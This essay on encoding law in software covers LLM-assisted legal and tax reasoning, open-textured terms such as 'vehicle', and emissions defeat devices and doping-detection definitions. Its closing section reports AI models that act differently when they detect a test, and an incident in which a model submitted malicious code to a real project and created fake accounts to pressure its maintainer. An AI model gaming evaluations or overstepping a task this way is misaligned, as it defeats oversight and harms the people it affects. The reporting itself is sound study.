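Another approach is to let the model handle the language and a conventional program handle the calculation. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, by Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, combines a language model with a symbolic solver, which applies rules step by step, to calculate the tax someone owes. An earlier version, *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025), uses a collection of tax cases called SARA. When the statutes and the facts of each case are already written in Prolog, a conventional program solves every case, while language models struggle with the same task. The solver therefore removes calculation errors,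 leaving the risk that the model gives it the wrong rules or facts.

### Formal checking as a training reward

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose using a formal checker to train models to translate law. The idea comes from mathematics, where a model writes a proof, a proof assistant accepts or rejects it, and training rewards the model for accepted proofs. Their design has three layers:

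1. A language model translates the law into an extended version of Catala with operators for obligation, permission, prohibition and time.
2. A small checking program, the kernel, looks for errors such as conflicts and missing results. It also tests general constraints. To check that tax is never negative, for example, a solver searches for any input that would make it negative. If it proves that none exists, the constraint holds for every taxpayer.
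3. A language model explains the result in ordinary language, based on the kernel's record of each step.

The design guarantees that the result of a calculation follows from the formalized rules. For questions of judgement, it guarantees only that the argument covers every required step and that the steps fit together logically.

Heydari and Leowald use the German law on deadlines as their example of a calculation. Suppose an event on 31 January 2026 triggers a one-month period. There is no 31 February, so the period ends on 28 February. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday 2 March. The kernel verifies that the final deadline never falls before the event or before the unadjusted date. Both checks are sensible, but a program that wrongly moved the deadline to Tuesday 3 March would pass them, and a lawyer who relied on it could file a day late.

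For the second level, they use the US Supreme Court's test for whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. The kernel checks that the argument addresses five factors, such as whether the activity is economic. It can't check whether the answers are right, so five weak answers would pass. The kernel's rules also encode an interpretation of the law. One factor is whether the statute requires a link to interstate movement. If that factor supports regulation, the kernel treats the argument as faulty, because the case should have ended at an earlier stage. As a result, the factor can never support regulation under this test.

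During training, the model writes several translations of the same provision. A translation gets full marks if it is well formed and passes a set of tests, partial credit if it is well formed but fails some of them, and zero otherwise. The training method then compares each score with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If partial credit is worth 0.5 and four translations score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first has an advantage of about 1.4. Training makes translations like the first more likely and translations like the last less likely.

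Heydari and Leowald call the kernel's verdict a "perfect reward signal" because the kernel is deterministic, so a model can't use persuasive wording to get a bad answer accepted. They accept the main objection, that a kernel given a mistranslated rule will verify a wrong conclusion. The training method makes this problem worse when every translation in a group shares a misreading that the tests miss. All of them get full marks, which leaves no differences to learn from, so the procedure discards the group.

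They propose catching misreadings by drawing tests from legal commentaries and worked examples, using software to generate many more inputs, and having experts review the code next to the statute. They also propose translating the code back into ordinary language and comparing the result with the original.

Each method helps with some errors. Generated inputs can expose conflicts and gaps, but someone still has to know the right answer to spot a misreading. Translating the code back into prose can hide an error if the same misunderstanding occurs in both directions. For example, the EU's driving rules define a week as Monday to Sunday, but a model might encode it as any period of seven days. The translation back may still say "week", which matches the Regulation's wording and hides the mistake. Tests based on commentaries are better because they come from outside the model. But if commentators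 disagree, as they might about the truck driver who rested in advance, the tests steer the model toward whichever reading their author preferred.

Heydari and Leowald mention work outside law in which several models formalize the same text and a program checks whether the results are equivalent. Agreement is reassuring if the translators make different mistakes. The legally trained encoders in Australia disagreed so often that a match between them would have been some evidence that their encoding was correct. But copies of one model may agree because they share a misunderstanding.

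Heydari and Leowald reply to the objection that ordinary legal chatbots can also misread the law, as well as miscalculate and invent sources. This is a good argument for checking the calculation, but it doesn't show that the reward would make models better at reading law, and Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that they have not yet tested the design against other systems. They also expect, partly on the basis of John Horty's model of precedent, that programs will be able to check a larger share of the law as courts settle more cases.

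### Policies for AI agents

So far the programs have calculated an answer for a person to use. Companies could also use machine-readable rules to control AI agents, which carry out tasks such as searching databases and sending messages without a person approving every step. In *Machine-readable governance* (September 2026), the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, announces a project to test whether rules such as the GDPR principle of purpose limitation can be written in existing machine-readable vocabularies and enforced when an agent uses data. The ODI has not reported results yet.

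A simple policy might let an agent query customer data only for a purpose on an approved list:

Query(agent, data, purpose) → Approved(data, purpose)

An enforcer like those for the GDPR can block any query that isn't approved. Suppose a policy lets a shop's agent request purchase records to detect stolen cards. The agent requests them for that purpose and summarizes each customer's habits, then ten minutes later uses the summaries to choose whom to send advertisements. The ODI calls this "purpose drift". The enforcer can miss it because the original query was allowed and the later step may not involve a query. To catch it, the policy's limits have to apply to the summaries too, much as the repaired US bank rule continued to apply to customer data when it passed from one company to the next. The program also depends on the agent to declare its purpose correctly, just as the hospital auditors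 depended on the labels that staff gave their messages.

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) object that rules written by the company deploying an agent can limit what the agent has access to but don't establish its legal authority to act. They propose a register that links every agent to a legally responsible person or company. "Smart legal instruments", which resemble contracts with executable clauses, would govern the agent's actions while it runs and take account of current legislation and court decisions.

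Registration would make it easier to find out who is liable when an agent causes harm. Checking each action against current law is much more ambitious. A program can check whether a payment exceeds an agent's limit, but deciding whether a message is misleading takes judgement, and the agent may send thousands an hour. Blycha and colleagues plan for both fixed clauses and clauses that require interpreting meaning. They list empirical validation as an open question.

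### When the text and the code differ

Placing code next to the legal text, as Catala does, makes differences between them easier to find but doesn't determine which version prevails. For statutes, the text usually prevails, because the legislature enacted it and the code is only someone's interpretation. Jespersen and colleagues' proposal to make the algorithm the official law would reverse this for truck drivers' hours. Drivers could then get a definite answer from the program, but those who can't read code would have to trust it to find out what the law is.

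The parties to a contract can choose for themselves whether the text or the code prevails. If the text prevails, someone may have to reverse payments the program has already made. If the code prevails, a party who read only the text may be bound by terms they never saw. *Programming Languages and Law* (Grimmelmann, 2022) suggests avoiding the choice by writing the terms once, in a special language, and having a program generate versions for people and computers.

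This would prevent many accidental differences between the text and the code, such as when someone changes the text and forgets to update the code. But a court would still have to interpret the generated text, and it might give "an annual fee" in Crafa's magazine subscription a different meaning from the one coded in the program.

A sensible compromise is to let the text prevail but allow a court to use the code as evidence of what the parties meant, provided both sides had a real chance to review it. For public benefits, the text alone should decide, since claimants have no say in the code. Claimants still need a way to find out when the code departs from the text. A family overseas with one child could have relied on article L755-12 against the French simulator only if someone had told them the simulator was wrong.

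## The bylaw against vehicles in the park

In the cases so far, encoders left many of the hardest terms, such as "obvious", "appropriate" and "legitimate interests", for a person to judge. More patient encoders might eventually define them all, but some legal terms may be impossible to define fully in advance. Legal philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, often using an imaginary bylaw that forbids vehicles in a public park.

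### Waismann's cat

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea of open texture in 1945. On his account, a term has open texture when neither its established use nor the facts determine whether it applies to some possible object (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019, *Open Texture and Analyticity*).

In Waismann's example, someone says there is a cat next door, goes to look, strokes the animal and hears it purr. If the animal later grew to a gigantic size or came back from the dead, the speaker could know everything about it and be unable to say whether it was still a cat, because English speakers have never had to decide.

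Waismann thought that even "gold" was open in this way, since a metal might pass every chemical test for gold and also emit a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers would now reply that chemists can settle such cases, because "gold" refers to whatever has a certain atomic structure. Shapiro and Roberts find open texture more plausible for artefacts, such as cars and tables. This makes the bylaw harder to encode, because scientific research cannot settle what a council meant by "vehicle".

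Open texture often appears when an assumption behind a word fails. People used the word "mother" on the assumption that the woman who produces an egg also carries the child, but reproductive medicine allowed these to be different women. Speakers can extend the old word, use it in two senses or invent new terms, such as "gestational mother". A judge has less freedom, because the parties need a decision under the words the legislature chose.

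### The toy car and the truck

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, introduced the bylaw. It plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart concluded that a general word has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases. In symbols, the bylaw is simple:

Vehicle(x) ∧ InPark(x) → Breach(x)

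The conclusion follows by deduction for a family car, but for roller skates someone must first decide whether Vehicle(x) is true. Hart argued that "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", and that a good decision depends on what the rule ought to achieve. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same boundary in tax software, where illegal results usually occur because someone put a real transaction in the wrong accounting category, not because the arithmetic is wrong.

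Hart later adopted Waismann's term, but Bix (1991) argues that Hart's version rests on policy rather than a theory of language. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that lawmakers should not even want a rule that settles every case in advance. A council that bans vehicles to keep the park quiet may never have considered a child's electric toy car, so it has not chosen between quiet and the child's enjoyment. It is better to make that choice when the case arises. Hart's argument is a reason to leave some terms undefined even if Waismann was wrong about language.

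Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, thought Hart had conceded too little. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he argued that people find the car an easy case only because they already have a rough idea of the bylaw's purpose. Whether the council wanted quiet or safety, it would want to keep out a noisy car. But suppose some residents want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal as a memorial, and others object that it is a vehicle. It is not obvious that the bylaw forbids the truck.

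Fuller's other example is a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. Police arrest a passenger who nodded off upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train, and a man who had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. A program that tests Asleep(x) ∧ InStation(x) would flag the passenger but not the man with the blanket. Fuller suggested that a judge could convict only the man with the blanket and still be faithful to the law, by reading "sleep" as spreading oneself out to spend the night.

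Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, takes Fuller to mean that a rule's language can never determine a legal outcome by itself. Fuller's examples don't quite prove this. One can accept that the truck is a vehicle and still argue for an exception, and the man with the blanket could fairly complain that the law only forbade sleeping. Citizens need to rely on a law's wording, especially when they face a fine.

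Still, Fuller's cases are more dangerous for an encoder than Hart's. A careful encoder would leave Vehicle(x) blank for roller skates, and a reviewer would see the blank. But any encoder would count a truck as a vehicle, so the program would report a breach for a truck mounted as a memorial, without any sign that the case was unusual. The encoder can add an exception for memorials only after thinking of that case.

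### What more definitions can cure

People often use "open texture" for any legal term that is hard to program. Four different problems are involved, and they have different remedies.

| Problem | Phrase | What is unsettled | Would more definitions cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Processing "on a large scale" (GDPR, Article 37) | The cut-off on a known scale | Yes, if an arbitrary line is acceptable |
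| Open texture | A "copy or replication" of personal data (GDPR, Article 17) | Whether the term covers a kind of case nobody foresaw | Only for kinds of case already known |
| Delegated discretion | "Reasonable steps" (GDPR, Article 17) | What the lawmaker left for others to decide | Only by taking the decision back |
| Contested values | Processing data "fairly" (GDPR, Article 5) | Which of several rival ideas should prevail | No, because any definition takes a side |

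The phrase "on a large scale" helps determine whether an organisation needs a data protection officer. Lawmakers could define it to mean processing data on at least 10,000 people. A program could then apply the rule, though a clinic with records on 9,900 patients would escape the duty, which may be unfortunate.

"Copy" is harder to define. The drafters of the erasure rule presumably had web pages and databases in mind, and it is unclear whether a language model trained on a page with personal data contains a copy of that data. In 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store personal data, while the European Data Protection Board concluded that whether a model is anonymous depends on the case. Lawmakers could add model weights to the definition, but they can't list technologies that do not exist yet.

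"Reasonable steps" leaves the amount of effort to the organisation and, eventually, to regulators and courts, who must consider cost and the available technology. A fixed list, such as "email the five largest search engines", would remove the uncertainty but override the lawmaker's decision to let the required effort vary between a village choir and a social network.

People can agree on every fact about a hiring tool and still disagree about whether it selects applicants "fairly". Suppose that 50 of 100 male applicants and 20 of 100 female applicants are qualified, and the tool selects exactly those 70 people. Its impact ratio for women is 20% ÷ 50% = 0.40. The tool is fair if fairness means treating equally qualified people equally, but not if it means equal selection rates, which someone might favor because women had less access to training. An encoder can program either definition, but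 doing so won't show which one the law should adopt.

### The case against law as code

Some scholars object to putting law into code at all, and not only to badly chosen definitions. Mireille Hildebrandt, in *Code-driven Law*, uses that phrase for legal norms or policies that someone has written in computer code. Laurence Diver, another legal scholar, warns of "computational legalism", in which people have to follow coded rules without any chance to question what the rules mean or whether they make sense. One can combine their objections into a single argument:

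1. Law has to govern cases that its authors did not foresee.
2. Whoever writes a rule in code fixes its interpretation in advance, whereas people interpret a written rule when they apply it.
3. Code takes effect immediately, so people can't dispute the interpretation first.
4. A norm that people can't contest is not law.
5. Therefore, code-driven law is not really law.

Suppose the council installs an automatic barrier that blocks anything heavier than 100 kg. The council enacted the ban, but the contractor who chose 100 kg interpreted it, and the barrier applies that interpretation. When a woman arrives on a mobility scooter, the barrier stays shut, although nobody has considered whether her scooter is a vehicle. Hildebrandt means this when she charges that code-driven law serves "to fold enactment, interpretation and application into one stroke".

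Codifying a norm requires foresight, and Hildebrandt's *Code Driven Law. Scaling the Past and Freezing the Future* questions whether people have enough of it. Legislators can't foresee everything either, and a program can return "unknown" instead of guessing, as Garg and colleagues' audit algorithm does. This works only if the encoder left the right term open. The contractor's barrier can't return "unknown", because every object has a weight.

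The claim that code fixes interpretation fits the barrier well, but not every use of code. Sileno (2024), in *Code-Driven Law NO, Normware SI!*, asks whether designers could keep enactment, interpretation and application separate. An uninterpreted predicate separates them to a modest degree, provided that someone has time to judge whether it applies.

Immediate effect is a much bigger problem for runtime enforcement than for monitoring. If a camera reports the scooter to a park warden, the rider can dispute the report before paying a fine. Sileno proposes that designers build in ways for people to appeal a program's decision and for courts to overrule it. But an appeal doesn't help much when the harm is immediate. An ambulance crew at a closed barrier needs an override button because an appeal would take too long.

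The last premise is a view about what law should be. *Legal Protection and its Dependencies on Text-driven Normativity*, from COHUBICOL, a research project that Hildebrandt led, argues that norms people can't contest in court are "discipline, management or administration". One can accept this and still use code, as long as a court can reject the code's reading. A formal right of appeal may not be enough, since a visitor who never learns about the 100 kg limit can't challenge it.

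So the argument applies strongly to the barrier but only weakly to a program that helps a warden review a log. COHUBICOL reached a similarly mixed view of Rules as Code, a movement to publish official machine-readable versions of laws. It found that some approaches could strengthen the practices that protect people, while others treat a rule as a mere instrument. Sileno adds that critics sometimes wrongly assume that code at least provides legal certainty. A program may have bugs, and whoever encoded the law may have misread it, so the program's answers look certain only when nobody can dispute them.

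### The moped, the scooter, the tricycle and the ambulance

Courts can settle some uncertain cases without writing a definition. Ben-Yami objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw a term's boundaries. Precedents can draw them too, and the philosopher John Horty has developed a formal model of how they do so.

Heydari and Leowald apply Horty's model, in which a precedent ranks reasons, to the park. Suppose a court bans a moped because it has a motor and can reach speeds dangerous to pedestrians (reason D), although people ride it for recreation (reason R). The decision ranks D above R, written R < D. A later court must base its decision on a reason present in its own case and can't contradict the ranking.

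| Object | Reason to ban | Reason to allow | Verdict after the moped case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorized scooter | D | R | Ban required |
| Child's tricycle | None | R | Ban forbidden |
| Ambulance | D | E (emergency use) | Open |

The court has to ban the scooter because allowing it for the sake of recreation would mean D < R, which contradicts the moped case. It can't ban the tricycle because there is no reason to. For the ambulance, no court has ranked D against E, so the court may decide either way, and its decision adds to the ranking.

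Only the scooter's verdict depends on the precedent. The tricycle would be allowed even if no court had heard a case about the park. The ambulance is also a useful case because it is clearly a vehicle in ordinary English. Horty argues that the model can do without Hart's settled core, which brings it closer to Fuller's view. The model would leave the question of the memorial truck open too, provided someone had listed "memorial" as a reason.

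Heydari and Leowald expect precedents to shrink the open area, and they are right if the list of reasons never changes and courts follow earlier decisions. With only D and R, the moped case settles every combination. Adding E doubles the number of combinations and leaves two open: D with E, and D with both R and E, as with a volunteer paramedic's motorbike that is also used for fun.

If the court allows the ambulance, then D < E, and it must also allow the motorbike, which has both emergency use and recreation in its favour. If the court bans the ambulance, then E < D, but the motorbike case remains open. Recreation and emergency use each rank below danger, but no court has decided whether the two together outweigh it.

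Each further reason doubles the number of combinations, so ten reasons produce 1,024. Precedent may still settle most real disputes, because the common ones may involve the same few reasons. If 95% of visitors with wheels bring bicycles, one decision about bicycles settles most of the warden's work. Precedent therefore shrinks the area left open when courts decide cases faster than new reasons appear. That seems plausible for a park but much less likely for AI law, where new kinds of product arrive every few months and the EU's Court of Justice usually takes more than a year to answer a national court's question.

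The model also takes the reasons as given. If the scooter's software limits it to 8 km/h inside the park, someone has to decide whether it is still "capable of speeds dangerous to pedestrians". The moped case has replaced a dispute about "vehicle" with one about "dangerous", and the new dispute is probably easier to argue about sensibly but no easier for a program to settle.

### Asking a model what counts as a vehicle

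*How Should AI Interpret Rules?* (2021) stated that the AI of its time could not do the reasoning needed to narrow an open-textured term. Today a warden could show a language model the bylaw and a photograph of a scooter and get a verdict with reasons in seconds. Someone encoding a rule could therefore leave "vehicle" or "reasonable" undefined and let a model judge each case.

Experiments in 2025 found two problems with this. In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Jonathan Choi found that models' interpretations of legal terms depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, the choice of model and the method of extracting an answer. Choi also compared the models with a survey of people and found that the models did not accurately assess ordinary meaning. In *Not Ready for the Bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues found that changing the format of an interpretive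 question could reverse a model's conclusion, and that the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

Newer models may be steadier. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran asked OpenAI's GPT-5 which state's law applied to a car accident, using a case from other researchers' experiment with 61 US federal judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did 52% of the time. This is strong evidence that a model can apply legal doctrine consistently, at least in one well-specified case. It doesn't show that the model would handle Fuller's railway station well, because the dispute there is about whether a judge should follow the words so closely. The judges' departures from the law might have been mistakes, or attempts to reach a fairer result.

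Agreement with people is also an imperfect test. If 60 out of 100 people think a mobility scooter is a vehicle, a model that always answers "yes" matches the majority, but its answers don't reflect the serious disagreement. The majority may be wrong about what is "reasonable". In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not having working radios that could have warned them of a storm, even though most of the industry didn't use radios. A model that had learned what tugboat owners usually did might have classified the liable owners' conduct as reasonable.

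The council could make the answers more consistent by fixing the model version and the prompt. But whoever writes the prompt becomes an encoder, and choosing between "Is this a vehicle?" and "Would this disturb people in the park?" means choosing between Hart's question and Fuller's. Fixing the model also settles much of the interpretation in advance, which is what Hildebrandt objects to in ordinary code. If the council updates the model every few months, a scooter could be legal in March and illegal in June with no change to the bylaw or the park.

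A model could still help by reviewing images before the warden does. It could sort a thousand camera images, give reasons for each doubtful one and suggest considerations the warden had missed, such as the truck's use as a memorial. The warden would decide whether to issue a fine, and the rider could appeal to a court. If the court ruled that the scooter was not a vehicle, the council would have to change the prompt, even if the model had given the opposite answer many times.

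## Diesel emissions tests: passing the check and defeating the purpose

A ban on vehicles in a park is hard to automate because nobody can list in advance everything that counts as a vehicle. A limit on a car's nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions avoids that problem because an instrument can measure them. Yet for about seven years Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that met the NOx limit in the official laboratory test but far exceeded it on the road.

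### A car that recognized its test

The limit exists because NOx damages people's lungs and helps form smog. Regulators couldn't follow every car, so they relied on a laboratory test. A technician puts the car on rollers, drives it through a fixed sequence of speeds and measures the exhaust. Using the same sequence each time makes the results comparable, but manufacturers know it in advance, so a programmer can write software that recognizes it.

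In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat diesel emissions tests. According to the EPA's notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software detected a test from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. Steering can reveal a test because nobody steers a car while it runs on rollers. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that Volkswagen told regulators the cars had a second engine calibration intended to run only during certification tests.

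In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drew attention to the problem by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. The US limit was 0.07 grams of NOx per mile.

| Car and setting | NOx compared with the limit | Grams per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagens in the laboratory | Within the limit | 0.07 or less |
| Volkswagen Passat on the road | 5 to 20 times | 0.35 to 1.4 |
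| Volkswagen Jetta on the road | 15 to 35 times | 1.05 to 2.45 |

The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the limit was achievable. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the cars' emissions reached up to 40 times the standard and that about 590,000 vehicles were involved.

These cars passed the test, but they did not comply with the law. Both US and EU law prohibit "defeat devices", meaning parts or software that make the emission controls less effective in normal driving. The ban has exceptions, the most important of which covers devices needed to protect the engine from damage. In simplified form, for car c:

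Lawful(c) → PassesTest(c) ∧ [ ¬WeakensControls(c) ∨ ProtectsEngine(c) ]

The laboratory checked only the first condition. Volkswagen's software violated the second because it weakened the emissions controls whenever it detected no sign of a test, whether or not the engine was at risk of damage. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion.

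### A definition of clean software

Inspectors still have to find the defeat devices that the law bans. In *Is your software on dope?*, D'Argenio, Barthe and colleagues (2017) propose a mathematical definition that a program could check. They call software "doped" if its manufacturer has hidden a function in it that favours someone against the interest of the user or society. Their simplest example is a printer that rejects compatible ink cartridges from other brands.

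This description depends on the manufacturer's intention, which is hard to establish. For instance, an update that disabled iPhones after unauthorised repairs looked deliberate but turned out to be a glitch. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore define clean software by its behaviour. A program is "robustly clean" if its outputs stay close to its test outputs whenever its inputs stay close to the test inputs. For a program S that always gives the same output for the same input:

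∀i ∈ Test ∀i′ [ distance(i, i′) ≤ κᵢ → distance(S(i), S(i′)) ≤ κₒ ]

Here κᵢ is the maximum distance an input may be from the test input and still be covered, and κₒ is the maximum distance then allowed between their outputs.

The worked example is a toy engine that injects a fluid to neutralise NOx. The throttle runs from 0 to 2, but the official test covers only values up to 1. Emissions equal throttle³ ÷ (2 × fluid dose). The honest program always sets the dose to throttle². The cheating program does so only during the test and otherwise sets the dose to the throttle value, which is too little at high throttle.

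| Throttle | In the test? | NOx, honest program | NOx, cheating program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | No | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 2 | No | 1 | 2 |

With κᵢ = 2 and κₒ = 1, the honest program is clean because its emissions never differ by more than 1. The cheating program's emissions rise by 1.5 between throttle 1 and throttle 2, so it is not clean.

The verdicts on these two programs depend on the bounds. If κₒ is 2, the cheating program counts as clean. If κₒ is 0.4, the honest program counts as doped, because its emissions rise by 0.5 between throttle values 1 and 2. A small κᵢ also makes the cheating harder to detect. If κᵢ is 0.1, an inspector can compare throttle 1 only with values up to 1.1, and at 1.1 the cheating program emits only 0.105 more than at 1.

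D'Argenio and colleagues also give a version in which the permitted difference in emissions grows with the distance from the test. If the permitted difference is half the distance, the cheating program fails at throttle 1.5, where it may emit at most 0.25 more than at throttle 1 but emits 0.625 more. But half is exactly the rate at which the honest program's emissions rise, and an inspector wouldn't know that rate for a real engine. D'Argenio and colleagues treat all these bounds as part of a contract that someone must supply. The law bans devices that weaken the controls in "normal" use, and whoever writes the contract has to define "normal" numerically.

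The definition still improves on a single test, because an inspector can detect Volkswagen's software only by comparing two runs of the same car. The monitors for privacy law read one log at a time, so they could not make that comparison. Inspectors would also have to keep the original emissions limit, since a car that emits ten times too much everywhere is consistent and therefore counts as "clean" under the definition.

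### The bounds on a real car

Biewer, Dimitrova and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space*, applied a version of this definition to a three-year-old Nissan diesel on rollers. They allowed the speed to differ from the official test by up to 15 km/h and the emissions by up to 180 milligrams per kilometre. The car emitted an average of 182 mg/km over two runs of the official test. They then drove variants of the test, some with its parts reordered and others with a wave added to the speed.

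| Variant | Largest difference in speed | NOx (mg/km) | Above the official test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered, run 1 | 3 km/h | 392 | 210 | Doped |
| Reordered, run 2 | 3 km/h | 316 | 134 | Passes |
| Wave, run 1 | 18 km/h | 483 | 301 | Passes, because the speed differed too much |
| Wave, run 2 | 13 km/h | 632 | 450 | Doped |

The first verdict depends on how the inspector compares speeds. The difference is 3 km/h if the inspector may match the run to any reordering of the official test. If the inspector must use the order the researchers planned, small errors by the driver raise the difference to 16 km/h. The run then no longer counts, so the car passes even though its emissions are the same.

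The emissions bound is generous too. This car's legal limit was 80 mg/km, but it could emit 80 in the official test and 250 in a slightly different one and still pass. On the other hand, a "doped" verdict doesn't prove that Nissan broke the law. Emission controls sometimes go through cleaning phases that an observer can't predict, and a court would also have to consider the exception for engine protection.

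The method could also help people oversee AI systems. In *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*, Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) imagine a university that uses software to score applicants. A monitor alerts the responsible employee when two similar applicants get very different scores. Someone still has to decide how much a difference in grades should matter compared with a difference in test results.

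### Why passing the check replaces the purpose

Volkswagen broke the law and hid it, but companies can also defeat a law's purpose openly and legally. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan called this "creative compliance" in *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991). For example, British companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts in their group accounts. Until 1989, a company counted as a subsidiary if another company held more than half of its shares or controlled the appointment of most of its directors. A firm could therefore take exactly half the shares, appoint half the directors and give those directors extra votes. It then controlled the other company but could leave that company's debts out of the group accounts.

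Hovnanian's planned default and lowering a hiring tool's official weight to escape New York's Local Law 144 are both examples of this kind of creative compliance. McBarnet and Whelan relied on interviews and documents, which are good evidence of how companies and their advisers use definitions, but not of how often they do it.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman described a slower process. Companies respond to a vague law by creating signs of compliance, such as an anti-discrimination policy or a complaints office. Other companies copy them, and eventually judges accept these signs as evidence that a company obeys the law. Edelman and colleagues tested this in *When Organizations Rule* (2011) with a random sample of 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more likely to infer from these signs that an employer had not discriminated,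 without asking whether the policies and offices worked.

Most disputes never reach a written opinion, so the sample doesn't show how employers treat their staff. Such structures also sometimes have an effect. A 2006 study of 708 American workplaces by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that diversity training did little to increase the share of women and Black people in management, while making particular people responsible for diversity did much more. Legislators wrote a presumption of conformity into the AI Act, so the acceptance of documented procedures doesn't depend on a gradual shift among judges.

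Economists explain the same pattern through incentives. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed mathematically in 1991 that when someone has several tasks but is rewarded only for the measurable ones, effort shifts away from the rest. Car makers' carbon dioxide figures fit this prediction. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group that worked with the West Virginia team, found that new European cars' real emissions exceeded the official figures by about 9% in 2001 and 42% in 2015. Drivers' habits explain some of this gap, but the group attributed most of its growth to manufacturers using loopholes in the test procedure, which they could do without a defeat device.

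### Four counterweights and what they cost

Courts can interpret an exception in light of the law's purpose. After the scandal, Volkswagen issued a software update for its European cars that reduced one emission control when the outside temperature was below 15 °C or above 33 °C. The company argued that the exception applied because the reduction protected the engine. The official European test took place between 20 and 30 °C, so the control worked fully during the test, but temperatures in Germany and Austria are below 15 °C for much of the year. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exception covers only immediate risks of damage or accident that make driving dangerous. It also ruled that a device that has to operate for most of the year cannot qualify, because the exception would then apply more often than the rule.

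The ruling served the purpose of clean air, but it came years after people had bought the cars. Germany's vehicle authority had also approved the update. A company that follows a regulator's interpretation of the law, as a bank might follow a regulator's reporting code, can still lose in court.

Legislators can go further and enact a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets tax authorities disregard a transaction that follows the wording of the law but abuses its purpose. As a pair of defeasible rules, for transaction x:

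Rule 1: MeetsWording(x) ⇒ TaxBenefit(x)

Rule 2: Abusive(x) ⇒ ¬TaxBenefit(x)

Rule 2 overrides Rule 1.

Canada's Supreme Court applied such a rule in *Deans Knight* (2023). Canadian law restricts the use of a company's past losses after someone acquires control of it, which normally means a majority of the votes. An investor obtained much the same power by contract without a majority, and the company used its old losses to reduce its taxes. Seven judges found this abusive. The eighth, Suzanne Côté, objected that Parliament had deliberately chosen a test based on votes and that taxpayers should be able to rely on it.

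Côté's objection has some force, because "Abusive" is an uninterpreted predicate that can override any other rule in the tax code. The objection is weaker when a company paid advisers to keep it just outside a definition, because that company knew it was taking a risk. McBarnet and Whelan also warned that broad principles may not stay broad, because companies press for detailed guidance and then work around it.

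A regulator can instead make the test harder to recognize. Since 2017, new types of car in the EU have also had to pass a test on real roads with portable equipment, in varying traffic and weather. The first version let diesel cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, or 168 mg/km, partly to allow for measurement error. Roadside measurements have since found much lower NOx emissions from diesels approved under this test than from those approved just before it was introduced. The test still has limits on temperature, altitude and driving style, and a manufacturer can design for those limits, but that is much harder than detecting one fixed sequence of speeds.

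Regulators can keep some tests secret. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports that a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers it would add checks for defeat devices. It declined to tell them what the checks were. In 2017 these checks led the EPA to accuse Fiat Chrysler of using undisclosed software in about 104,000 diesel vehicles. Secret tests need not make the law uncertain if the regulator publishes the limit and the range of conditions in which it applies. Manufacturers then know their duty but not which drive the inspector will choose.

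### AI models that notice a test

Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, applies the term "defeat device" from car law to AI. A model has a defeat device if its input contains a signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and its behaviour changes with that signal in an undisclosed way that improves its test result. For example, in April 2025 Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second, but released a different version.

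Meta's staff chose which version to submit, and Volkswagen's engineers wrote the switch, but Ferrara argues that models can also learn during training to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. An inspector would then find no suspicious code and no engineer responsible for the deception. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research reports experiments in which suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, and adding such awareness reduced it.

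Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat reality as a test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network while the model had access to the real internet. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. No harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs.

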